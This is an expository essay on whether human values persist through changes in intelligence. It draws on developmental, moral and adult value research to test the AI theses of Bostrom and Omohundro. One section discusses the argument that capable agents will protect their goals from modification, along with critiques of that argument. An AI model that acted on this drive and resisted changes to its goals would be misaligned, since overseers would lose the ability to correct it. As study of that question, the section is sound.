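# Do human values survive changes in intelligence, and what does that suggest about AI?

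## What it means for values to survive a change in intelligence

A person's values are the lasting, general aims and standards by which she ranks outcomes and conduct, such as honesty, security, or the welfare of strangers. Her mental ability grows steeply in childhood, levels off, and declines in old age, sometimes severely through disease. Mental ability also differs between adults, and average test scores rose over much of the twentieth century. Psychologists have measured values alongside many of these changes. Their results bear on whether a mind that becomes much more (or less) intelligent keeps caring about the same things, though psychologists rarely set out to answer that question.

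People who build advanced AI, or worry about it, want to know whether a system with acceptable aims will still have them once it is far more capable. Advocates of human intelligence amplification (deliberately making people more intelligent through drugs, devices, genetic changes or a working copy of the brain in software) disagree about whether their own candidates' values would survive. Nobody has a superintelligent mind to examine, and people are the only minds whose values anyone has observed over decades while their intelligence changed, so the evidence from people is the place to start.

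### Values and intelligence

Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used theory of values, gives them six features. Values are beliefs tied to feelings. They name goals that a person finds desirable, they apply across situations (unlike an attitude to one politician or a rule about table manners), and they serve as standards for judging actions and people. These features make a value different from a passing want or an opinion about a particular thing. Each person also ranks their values, and the ranking guides action when two values conflict. The ranking matters most here, because nearly everyone cares about both safety and freedom, but people differ in which they put first.

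Schwartz's theory has ten basic values in four higher-order groups.

| Group | Basic value | What the person is after |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
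| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

Hedonism also partly belongs with self-enhancement. The ten values form a circle in which neighbours share a motive and opposites conflict, so anything that raises self-direction should tend to lower conformity. Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that samples from 67 nations fit this structure. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the list had missed and found no eleventh value, though Schwartz concedes that no test could settle whether the list is complete.

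Psychologists typically measure values by describing a fictional person ("Being very successful is important to him or her") and asking respondents how much they resemble that person, on a six-point scale. They then group the answers into ten broad values. This breadth is a weakness here because a value's score can stay the same while the answers behind it change. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) split the ten values into twenty single items and found that items under the same value can show different patterns with age.

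"Intelligence" can refer to IQ, raw ability or capability. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles with shapes, and general intelligence is what these tests of different mental abilities have in common. Testers usually report it as IQ, which they scale to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 within each age group. A girl who scores 100 at six and again at sixteen has kept her place among her peers, but her raw ability, meaning the difficulty of the problems she can solve on one scale for all ages, has grown enormously. Growing up therefore brings a huge gain in raw ability even if IQ stays the same, whereas a comparison between two forty-year-olds usually concerns IQ. Writers on AI often have in mind the broader idea of a capability gain, which is any increase in what an agent can work out or bring about. For example, a search engine increases its user's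 capability without making her more intelligent in either of the other senses.

### Three tests of survival

Suppose a woman's reasoning improves a great deal between fifteen and forty-five. To judge whether her values survived, one could compare her priorities at the two ages, ask whether the fifteen-year-old would have accepted the change, or observe whether she still behaves the same way. The answers can differ.

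Priorities are the easiest to measure, and the usual statistic is easy to misread. Researchers often report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a value at two times. A correlation of 1 means that everybody kept their place relative to everybody else. Here are five invented people:

| | Stimulation at 15 | Stimulation at 45 | Security at 15 | Security at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
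| Ana | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Ben | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Chen | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Dora | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Emil | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Rank-order stability is exactly 1 for both values, yet all five people put novelty above safety at fifteen and did the reverse at forty-five. That reversal shows up in the averages, and a shift in an average is called a mean-level change. But the averages would not have moved if Ana and Emil had swapped scores and the others had kept theirs, so a claim that values are stable has to be checked against both measures.

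A low stability figure from a short questionnaire may also reflect noise in the questionnaire more than change in the people. In the data of Gvirtz and colleagues, the two security items have a Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, of .29, against .79 for benevolence. If .29 were the true reliability, people whose regard for security had not changed at all would still show a correlation of only about .29 between two sittings. Alpha probably understates the reliability here, since one item concerns being organised and the other stable government, and few people would expect those to be closely related.

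The test of endorsement asks something that no repeated questionnaire contains. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of somebody who decides to have a child. She may not much like children, and she can predict that she will come to love this one for its own sake. She goes ahead anyway. Her priorities will change, and her earlier self has signed off on it. At the other extreme is value drift, a change that the earlier self would reject and that no reason the person accepts brought about, as when a man's kindness wears away over ten years of heavy drinking. Between the two sits the schoolboy patriot who reads a lot of history and ends up a pacifist. The boy would have called it betrayal, while the man can give his reasons and stands by them. This is an endorsed change, in the sense that the person accepts it on reflection, but it fails the earlier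 self's test. (It also shows why the later self's approval is cheap evidence, because people tend to approve of the values they now have.)

Conduct is the roughest test of whether values have survived. According to Schwartz, values influence action when the situation makes them relevant and the person ranks them high, so a new job can change what someone does without changing what she cares about. A man who has stopped valuing honesty may also keep telling the truth as long as others check. Conduct is still useful because some people, such as small children and patients with advanced dementia, cannot report their values reliably, so their behavior is most of the evidence.

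### Ends and means

A four-year-old desperately wants a toy fire engine, but at nine he doesn't care about it. Whether he has lost a value depends on why he wanted the toy. If he wanted it because it got his older brother to play with him, and he now gets his brother's company through football, then only the means has changed. His final value, the thing he wanted for its own sake, is intact. Bostrom likewise allows that artificial agents will routinely revise their subgoals as they learn. A gain in intelligence should change many of an agent's means, since finding better ones is much of what intelligence is good for.

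This distinction is easy to misuse. In hindsight, one can nearly always find a final value broad enough to have survived, such as the boy's desire for fun. A claim that a value survived is informative only if the person making it names the final value before looking at the later data. Questionnaires are of limited help here because people can give the same answer for different reasons. One respondent may rate power highly because she enjoys being in charge, and another because money protects her children.

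### What the theories predict

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act; the person must already have some desire. On this view, better reasoning helps people find better ways to get what they want, but doesn't by itself change what they ultimately want. Their ultimate desires can still change through hormones, habit or company.

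According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant mind could in principle have nearly any final goal, and so could a dull one. By intelligence he means skill at forecasting, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is closely related to Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate, but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them.

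The orthogonality thesis claims only that any combination of intelligence and final goals is possible in principle. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that many readers take "orthogonal" in its statistical sense, as "not correlated", which is a much stronger claim. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues from this possibility to a modest practical conclusion, that we should not presume an agent is moral because it is highly intelligent. No survey of humans could overturn that possibility. Even if ten thousand adults showed a strong correlation between IQ and universalism, a single brilliant sadist would still illustrate the thesis. But human evidence can test the Humean expectation about how values actually change. Final priorities that held steady through a large gain in raw ability would support it, while final values that shifted because people reasoned better,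 with upbringing and circumstances equal, would count against it.

The rationalist view, which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, is that a fully rational being would also be moral, so better reasoning should bring values closer to moral truth. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) compares this view with the Humean one and calls the Humean one reasonable, because designers could build minds to make paperclips, win at chess or comfort the lonely, and it would be odd to expect them all to want the same things. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This reply has less force for people, in whom the abilities to plan and to reflect morally usually occur together, so the human record is a fairer test of rationalism than a thought experiment about paperclips.

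If rationalism is right, people who start with different values should move closer together as their reasoning improves, and they should be able to state the arguments that changed their minds. If the best reasoners end up with widely different values, or use their skill to defend whatever values they started with, that counts against rationalism. Convergence alone would not prove it, since people who share schools and newspapers also become more alike.

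On a third view, learning partly builds values, so values change with what a person can learn and do. Schwartz finds that people typically give more importance to values they can attain in their circumstances and less to those they can't. Power and security are exceptions, because hardship makes both more important. Jobs that leave room for choice raise self-direction at the expense of conformity. Intelligence could therefore alter values without anyone reasoning about ends, if more intelligent people get jobs with more freedom and those jobs change what they value. Learning can also produce an ontology shift, a change in what someone believes the world is made of, which may leave a value without its object. For example, a man who lives to honour his ancestors' spirits loses the object of that value if he stops believing in spirits.

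In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) makes a more radical argument for tying intelligence to values. Any real situation offers far more possible actions and consequences than a physical computer could evaluate. Evolved preferences rule most of them out in advance, much as a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. An intelligence without such preferences would be overwhelmed by options. If Heylighen is right, some combinations of goal and ability that Bostrom counts as possible in principle may be impossible to build. The argument shows that a capable mind needs many values, but not that those values must change as the mind improves. The learning view does claim that they must, and it predicts that the same gain in ability should push values in different directions in societies that reward different things. If values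 instead moved in the same direction everywhere, that would favour the rationalist, and if they didn't move at all, that would favour Hume.

### Whether a capable agent protects its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason, missing from Hume's picture, for an agent to *defend* its values. Suppose a system can rewrite its own software and judges every action, including a rewrite, by its present goals. Making itself faster would help it for the rest of its existence, but by the standard of its present goals, even a slight change to those goals would do harm for just as long. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent would spend its future working against what it now wants. The system will therefore protect its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, calls such tendencies drives, meaning only that they appear unless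 something explicitly counteracts them.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change its own goals. Omohundro mentions goals that refer to their own stored form, goals that take up too much space to be worth storing, and a taste for revenge that an agent adopts to deter attackers. Bostrom adds that an agent might want to become a different sort of agent, such as a more compassionate one.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the argument that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she drops the goal on the first day. She doesn't paint on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to take the means to an end she has at the time. A critic in the online discussion of the paper answers that she fails when she drops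 the goal, because she still has it at that moment and chooses something that will defeat it.

Another participant clarified the disagreement with formulas for two kinds of agent. The first maximises $E[\sum_t V_0(s_t)]$, so it scores every future state $s_t$ by the values $V_0$ it has today. The second maximises $E[\sum_t V_t(s_t)]$, so it scores each state by the values it will have at the time. Omohundro's conclusion that agents will try to preserve their values follows for the first kind. The second kind doesn't have that reason to preserve them, and would switch to goals that are easy to satisfy. Whether a given mind is more like the first or the second is an empirical question.

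Bostrom remarks that humans often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. If Omohundro's argument that capable agents protect their goals applied to people, more intelligent people should have more stable values and work harder to keep them, for example by making vows or choosing their company carefully. Finding no link between intelligence and stable values would weaken the argument as a forecast about human-like minds. It would weaken it less as a forecast about machines that can inspect and edit their own goals, which no human can do.

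### Three ways of collecting the evidence

The easiest design compares different people at one time. Gvirtz and colleagues had 80,814 participants aged 18 to 75, recruited through an online quiz that matched people to *Star Wars* characters. However, their average age was 27.5, and the smallest age group had only 25 members. A bigger problem is that sixty-year-olds and twenty-year-olds differ in more than age. Schwartz separates the effects of physical ageing, of life stage (small children at home, widowhood) and of cohort, meaning the history that one generation shares. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that older people in much of the world put economic and physical security further ahead of self-expression than younger people do, and he attributed this to their less secure youth. If he is right, old and young people could differ without anyone's values having changed. Comparisons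 between adults of high and low IQ have the same flaw, because the two groups also differ in parents, schooling and work.

Following the same people over time shows change within a person, and only this design can measure rank-order stability. It is poor at isolating causes, because between five and fifteen a child gains not only reasoning power but also friends, hormones and ten years of instruction in how to behave. Any of these could explain a change in values, but if values stay the same while ability multiplies, that is informative even without separating the causes, unless several influences happened to cancel out. People also drop out of these studies, and those who leave may differ from those who stay.

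To find a cause, researchers look for an outside event that changes ability for reasons unrelated to a person's values. For example, a law might keep everyone born after a certain date in school for an extra year. Pupils born just before and just after that date should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference in their values probably comes from the extra year. It need not come from a gain in *intelligence*, though, because the pupils also had different classmates and heard their teachers' opinions during that year. Disease also lowers ability without the patient's choosing, but this problem can be more severe because disease can destroy the tissue that emotion and evaluation depend on along with the tissue that reasoning depends on. The most informative patients have selective damage that largely spares their reasoning but transforms their conduct, or the reverse.

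## Childhood, when mental ability grows fastest

A newborn cannot follow a sentence, but by age twelve most children can read a novel, work out a percentage and keep a secret to gain an advantage. No later period of life brings a comparable gain in raw ability. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith (2017), in *Intelligence as a Developing Function*, distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, learned skill and knowledge such as vocabulary. Fluid intelligence peaks early and declines gradually through adulthood. Crystallised intelligence generally keeps growing, but an adult who learns new words is adding to a language she already has. If a large gain in raw ability were enough to overturn a mind's values, one would expect to see that happen in childhood.

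IQ scores don't show this gain because they compare each child only with others of the same age. A boy whose IQ falls from 110 to 100 between the ages of six and sixteen scores lower relative to others his age, but he has still become far better at puzzles.

Children's rankings in mental ability change a good deal as they grow. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith report that scores at age one correlate only .16 with scores at seventeen. The correlation is .44 for tests at three and a half, .67 at six and .77 at eight. Part of the early instability comes from the tests, since infant scales often mix motor skills with mental ones and toddlers are hard to test. Even if rankings were stable, comparing quick and slow eight-year-olds would miss the large gain in ability that comes with age, so the most useful experiments compare children of different ages.

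### Do infants prefer helpers?

In 2007 the psychologists Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants of six and ten months prefer those who help others. If this is right, at least one part of adult morality is present before nearly all of the growth in mental ability, and one could ask whether it lasts.

*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the puppet show used in the experiments. A wooden circle with large eyes tries twice to climb a steep hill and slides back. On the third attempt, either a helper pushes it to the top from below or a hinderer pushes it down from above. The infant watches both versions in turn until it loses interest, and then an experimenter holds out the two characters for it to choose from. Infants of both ages tended to reach for the helper. When the climber was an eyeless block that never moved by itself, they chose the character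 that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down equally often, so a liking for upward movement did not explain the result.

Scarf and colleagues suggested that babies may just like bouncing, since the climber in the original show bounced up and down after reaching the top. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it there, ten-month-olds reached for the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's pupils in Scarf's videos moved freely and often pointed downhill, so infants may not have understood where it was trying to go. She showed both sets of videos to new infants, and 20 of 24 chose the helper with her videos, compared with 9 of 24 with Scarf's. Because the climber bounced at the top in both sets, bouncing alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

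Larger and more independent tests have been less favorable to the original finding. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants with detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure, and 16 reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reported a replication by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. They tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Just over 49 percent of those chose the helper, which is close to chance. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop.

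Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review that Hamlin co-wrote, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that a null result could reflect the infants, the particular puppet show, or even some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a positive result, but it used a different scene, involving a ball, and measured how long infants looked at each character. Looking time may be more sensitive than a single reach, but it is harder to interpret, since a baby may look longer out of interest, confusion or surprise.

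The evidence from the hill experiment is too weak to support a claim that morality is present from the start. Even a solid result would not settle much, because reaching for a friendly puppet shows only a liking, while a value in the sense used here is a lasting standard that also applies to one's own conduct. Researchers also cannot yet trace an infant's preference forward into the child's later values. As McMillan and colleagues explain, a task can detect a tendency in a group of infants while revealing little about whether the same infant would respond the same way a week later.

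### Sharing sweets

Older children can give things up, which makes their choices more informative. In *Egalitarianism in young children* (2008), Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach had 229 Swiss children aged three to eight divide sweets between themselves and a partner. The partner was anonymous and each game was played only once, so the child had no reason to expect a favour in return. In every game, one option gave each child one sweet. The percentages here are for children whose partner came from their own playschool, kindergarten or school.

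| Game | The alternative to one sweet each | Chose equality at 3–4 | At 5–6 | At 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1 for me, 0 for the partner | near chance | near chance | 78% |
| Envy | 1 for me, 2 for the partner | near chance | near chance | 80% |
| Sharing | 2 for me, 0 for the partner | 9% | 22% | 45% |

Only in the sharing game must a child give something up to make the shares equal, and children's willingness to do so rose about fivefold. Their preference for equal shares grew, but the envy game counts against saying that they became kinder. A child in that game can give the partner an extra sweet without losing any, and most seven- and eight-year-olds refused. The proportion of children who gave the partner as much as possible in both games that required no sacrifice fell from 43 percent at ages three to four to 16 percent at seven to eight. The preference for equality seems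 to have partly replaced generosity, though some of the youngest children were probably choosing at random.

The preference for equality also applied mainly to children from the same school. When the partner came from a different school, only 12 percent of seven- and eight-year-olds shared at a cost to themselves, and willingness to share with outsiders, if anything, fell slightly with age. Better reasoning had not led these children to treat all partners alike. Egalitarianism also does not keep rising with age. When Fehr later ran the same games with money for eight- to seventeen-year-olds, equal splits mattered less to them from about age twelve.

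The Swiss experiment cannot separate the effects of growing up from the effects of Swiss teachers and customs. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged four to fifteen in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children in each pair sat facing each other, and an experimenter divided small treats between them. One child, the actor, could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither child got anything. Some divisions were equal. In others, the actor would get one treat and the partner four, or the actor four and the partner one. A child who rejects unequal divisions more often than equal ones is giving up treats to avoid inequality. Generosity cannot explain this, because the partner loses treats too.

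In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that left them with less. Canadian and American children did so by the age of four to six, and the Mexican children, from a small Maya community, by ten. Children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject divisions that left them with more, and they did so several years later. According to the Harvard Gazette (2015), children around Boston began to do this at about eight, and those who turned down the larger share explained that "it was not fair".

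Blake and colleagues also suggest that a child who refuses four treats may be protecting her reputation as somebody worth playing with, so that fairness is only a means to being liked. Because the partner was sitting across the table, the experiment can't show whether she cares about fairness itself or about her reputation. Fehr's games are better evidence because they were anonymous, and in them older children were more willing to share even when it left them with less. Still, an eight-year-old may not fully believe that nobody will find out.

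The differences between societies are some evidence against the rationalist view, which predicts that children everywhere will move towards the same standard as they learn to reason. Children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal also gain enormously in mental ability, yet they did not come to reject an unfair advantage over the ages tested. Rationalists can reply that these children might do so as adolescents or adults. The differences are expected if learning partly builds values, since societies reward and teach different things. The Ugandan result may even be an example, because the schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who could have passed on Western norms. Humeans, who think that reasoning alone doesn't alter final desires, can accept all of these results, because nothing in either experiment shows that children reasoned their way to equal shares.

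Blake and colleagues note that American preschoolers already know the norm of equal division but are reluctant to follow it when they would have to give something up, even if the other child deserves more. This suggests that something besides knowledge of the rule changes between the ages of four and eight. Steinbeis and Singer found one possible change when they had children play Fehr's three games. Older children were less inclined to leave their partner with as little as possible, and a decline in the emotions that come from comparing oneself with others accounted for part of this.

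### Kohlberg's stages

Games with sweets show what children do, but the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg wanted to know how they think, so he interviewed them about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz cannot afford the only drug that might save his dying wife, and the child has to say whether he should steal it. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg was more interested in the child's reasoning than in the answer. From a core sample of 72 boys, he derived six stages of moral reasoning, in which each later stage is supposed to reorganise and improve on what came before.

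Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues tested the sequence in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). Unlike the experiments with sweets, their study tracked changes in the same people, following 58 boys aged 10, 13 or 16 for twenty years. The last column below shows how the use of each kind of reasoning changed between ages 10 and 24, based on the textbook publisher Macmillan's summary of the data, *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*.

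| Stage | What makes an act right | Course from 10 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment by those in authority | Falls sharply in early adolescence |
| 2 | It serves one's interests, or repays a favour | Falls sharply in early adolescence |
| 3 | It is what a good son, husband or friend would do | Rises, then falls |
| 4 | It upholds the law and keeps society working | Rises steadily |
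| 5 | It respects rights and rules that people could agree on | Rises, but remains rare |

Kohlberg's sixth stage appeals to universal principles of justice. Very few young men reasoned even at stage 5, so the study provides much more evidence about how people come to think in terms of relationships and social order than about how they reach the highest stages.

More intelligent people tend to reason at higher moral stages. In a 1984 review, Kohlberg put the correlation between intelligence and moral stage at .30 to .50, which means that intelligence is associated with 9 to 25 percent of the variation in moral reasoning. This fits the theory that moral stages depend on general reasoning ability, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

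The main difficulty for this question is that the interview scores how people justify their choices, and their justifications can change while their concerns stay the same. A boy might say at ten that Heinz should steal the drug because Heinz would be lonely without his wife, and at twenty-four that he should steal it because a life matters more than property. His score would rise from stage 2 to stage 5, though he wanted the wife to live both times. He may have acquired a new value, or only a better way to express an old one. We would expect scores to correlate with IQ even if more intelligent boys were only better at explaining their choices.

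Kohlberg's side can answer that a person's reasons are part of what he cares about. If Heinz barely knew the dying woman, the ten-year-old's argument for stealing would fail, but the twenty-four-year-old's would still hold, so the two would give different advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* makes the related claim that the cognitive abilities behind moral development are themselves moral in important respects. There is also some evidence from conduct. In a study of 33 boys aged about ten and a half, those with more mature moral judgment resisted temptation better in a test of honesty, and their classmates more often thought of them as concerned for others. The association held after the researchers controlled for intelligence, so fluency alone doesn't explain it. But the sample was small, and being decent might be what leads boys to take an interest in moral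 questions.

In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements typical of Kohlberg's different stages by moral sophistication. The students' ordering matched Kohlberg's. If people recognise later reasoning as better, it is more plausible that they endorse having moved on to it, though a person can find an argument sophisticated without being persuaded by it.

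Carol Gilligan argued that the theory is sexist, and the longitudinal sample was entirely male. Richard Shweder accused it of cultural bias. If either critic is right, it is risky to assume that minds naturally follow this sequence as they improve. Even if the whole theory is correct, it describes only how people reason. A boy who reaches stage 4 has not necessarily come to rank security above pleasure, or his family above his career.

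Schwartz's ten values are more relevant because they concern priorities. We would want to know whether a child already treats the values as a system, in which being in charge conflicts with being helpful, for example, and whether the same child still puts the same values first a few years later. A child could easily understand such conflicts long before she has settled priorities. Gvirtz and colleagues observe that relatively few studies have examined how values develop over the course of life. Their own participants were all adults, and their questionnaire asks people to compare themselves with a described stranger, which would be hard for a four-year-old. Earlier studies that they review found that priorities also change after childhood, with a shift towards self and growth in adolescence.

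### Forming a value and keeping one

Three-year-olds keep the sweets and many eight-year-olds share them, probably because children form a value about sharing as their ability grows. A three-year-old who takes both sweets probably wants them and has no general view about shares. He need not have a lasting standard that puts his interests above other people's, so he may have no value to give up when he starts sharing. The difference between the ages therefore doesn't show that values fail to survive a large gain in intelligence.

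Most children become tolerably decent adults as their reasoning improves greatly, but the optimistic conclusion that decency is safe in a growing mind does not follow, for a similar reason. Parents, teachers and other children correct them throughout. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the children in their study probably learned from school that equality is a rule the authorities endorse. They also found that children without siblings were 28 percent more likely to share, which reasoning ability is unlikely to explain. Children's brains are also maturing, and hormones begin to matter towards the end of this period. Greater ability does not seem to be enough by itself to make children decent, as cases of frontal brain damage in infancy also suggest.

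Researchers could partly separate ability from age by comparing children of different ages who solve the same number of puzzles. A six-year-old who solves as many as the average eight-year-old should share like an eight-year-old if reasoning ability drives the growth of fairness, and like other six-year-olds if age and experience drive it. Kohlberg's correlations suggest that ability makes some difference to moral reasoning, but the games described here do not show whether it affects how much children share when it leaves them with less.

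The dislike of getting less than others is the best candidate for a value that lasts through childhood. It appears early in several societies, and it grew stronger with age in six of the seven that Blake and colleagues tested. But this doesn't show that any child kept the value, because the four-year-olds and the twelve-year-olds were different children. A group can show the same concern at every age even if individual children gain and lose it at different times.

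Children also do little to defend whatever aims they start with. Omohundro argues that a capable agent protects its goals because it judges any change to them by the goals it has now, but this applies only to an agent that can foresee the change. A four-year-old may protest when he has to share a toy, but he doesn't object to becoming someone who shares willingly, because he has no idea that this will happen. If he is like the American preschoolers, he may even agree that sharing is right. His later fairness then seems to pass the test of endorsement, since he has begun to follow a rule he already accepted. However, a small child's agreement with what adults have told him is weak evidence of what he cares about.

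To find out whether values survive a gain in mental ability, researchers need to start with people who already hold lasting standards and question them again after the gain. By their early teens, children can usually say what they think matters and why, and their reasoning still has room to improve.

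## Adolescence to middle age, in ordinary and in gifted people

Most people's mental ability changes far less between about twenty and forty-five than it did in childhood. If their values still change during those years, something other than a change in intelligence can explain it. Changes in teenagers' values, which happen while their ability is still growing, should therefore be compared with this adult baseline.

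### Two German panels

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed two groups of Germans from the same generation. The smaller group was 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, who were part of a study begun in 1985 on life under nuclear threat. Researchers first asked them about their values in 1999, when they were 28 on average, and again every three and a half years until they were 46. The larger group was 7,833 people from a nationally representative household survey. The survey included questions about values eight times between 1990 and 2016, as the group's average age rose from 21 to the mid-forties.

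The activists rated ten terms, such as "politeness" and "social power", and people in the household survey rated how important various life goals were. Smallenbroek and colleagues sorted both sets of answers into Schwartz's four groups of values. The fit is imperfect, particularly for conservation, which in the household survey consists of the goals of having children and a happy relationship. The table gives some of the rank-order correlations, with the average ages at the two sittings.

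| | Activists, 28 to 32 | Activists, 42 to 46 | Population, 21 to 23 | Population, 26 to 35 | Population, 42 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | .55 | .67 | .55 | .47 | .65 |
| Conservation | .69 | .54 | .46 | .50 | .72 |
| Self-enhancement | .63 | .60 | .43 | .49 | .64 |
| Self-transcendence | .58 | .48 | .35 | .32 | .56 |

In the general population, people's rankings relative to one another were more stable over four years in their forties than over two years in their early twenties. But the activists' rankings on conservation and self-transcendence became less stable with age. None of these correlations spans more than about nine years, so they don't show how well a woman's priorities at 21 predict her priorities at 46.

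The averages also changed. Among people without a degree, openness to change fell from 3.00 to 2.57 on the survey's four-point scale between 1990 and 2016, and self-enhancement (here, career success and being able to afford things) fell from 3.21 to 2.86. Conservation rose from 3.11 to 3.47. At 21, these people rated career and money slightly above family on average, but by their mid-forties they rated family far higher. The activists changed less, putting self-transcendence first throughout. Its average rose only from 6.19 to 6.41 on a nine-point scale, though conservation overtook openness to change.

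Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that careers, children and other life events explain much of this. Few people would call it value drift when a new father starts to put his family first, but the surveys did not measure whether participants welcomed the changes. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed a Dutch panel of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70 and found that values kept changing within individuals beyond forty-five, until late adulthood. They found few differences between generations, which makes it harder to attribute the age differences to the conditions in which each generation grew up.

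In the German study, Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute over 40 percent of the variation in the activists' values, and about half of it in the general population, to change within individuals. But these figures also include differences caused by careless answers, or by someone reading the word "success" differently from one survey to the next. Steady individual trends explained only about 3 to 6 percent of the variation among the activists and 5 to 10 percent in the general population.

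### Correcting for measurement error

Because noise in a questionnaire lowers the correlation between two sittings, researchers often correct for it. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire at the two sittings, meaning the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If the observed correlation is .50 and the reliability is .80 both times, the corrected correlation is .50/.80, or about .62. In *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019), a study of the personality traits of 1,795 Americans over fifty years from adolescence, the correction raised the average correlation from .23 to .31.

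The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. In Gvirtz and colleagues' data, security had an alpha of .29. If we used that as the reliability, an observed correlation of .50 would become 1.7, which is impossible.

Another way to estimate reliability is to compare a short interval with a long one. In the 1930s, the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly gave engaged couples a values test by Allport and Vernon, and he tested them again twenty years later. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a blog post by a psychologist, compares Kelly's results with correlations over one year. The one-year correlation reflects random error and one year of real change, while the twenty-year correlation reflects the same error and twenty years of change. If people change at a constant rate, and $s$ is the true correlation from one year to the next, then for religious values

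$$.75 = \rho s, \qquad .60 = \rho s^{20}$$

This gives $s = (.60/.75)^{1/19} \approx .988$ and a reliability of about .76. The true twenty-year correlation is therefore .60/.76, or about .79. The last column gives the results of the same calculation for all six themes of the test.

| Theme | What a high scorer cares about | After 1 year | After 20 years | After 20 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
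| Theoretical | Knowledge and truth | .71 | .51 | .71 |
| Economic | Usefulness and wealth | .72 | .50 | .68 |
| Aesthetic | Beauty and form | .71 | .52 | .72 |
| Social | The welfare of other people | .68 | .32 | .45 |
| Political | Power and influence | .75 | .49 | .64 |
| Religious | Faith and the unity of things | .75 | .60 | .79 |

Most of these adults' values were quite stable over two decades that included a world war. Replication Index points out that some influences on personality may never change, so assuming a constant rate of change may even understate how stable values are over long periods.

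Concern for other people was by far the least stable theme. Self-transcendence also had the lowest correlation at most intervals in the German household survey, although it was measured with only two items, so random error could explain part of this. These results mean that the people who cared most about others at the start were often not the ones who cared most later, not that people stopped caring.

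The choice of questionnaire can strongly affect how stable values appear. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* reports correlations of only .13 to .23 over nine years in a panel of adults whose average age was 45 at the start, though average scores showed no overall trend. The two German groups, at a similar age, had correlations of .48 to .72 over about four years. The longer interval should explain some of the difference, but Kelly's couples had higher correlations than the nine-year panel even after twenty years, so the panel's questionnaire probably explains much of the rest.

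### The values people rank highest

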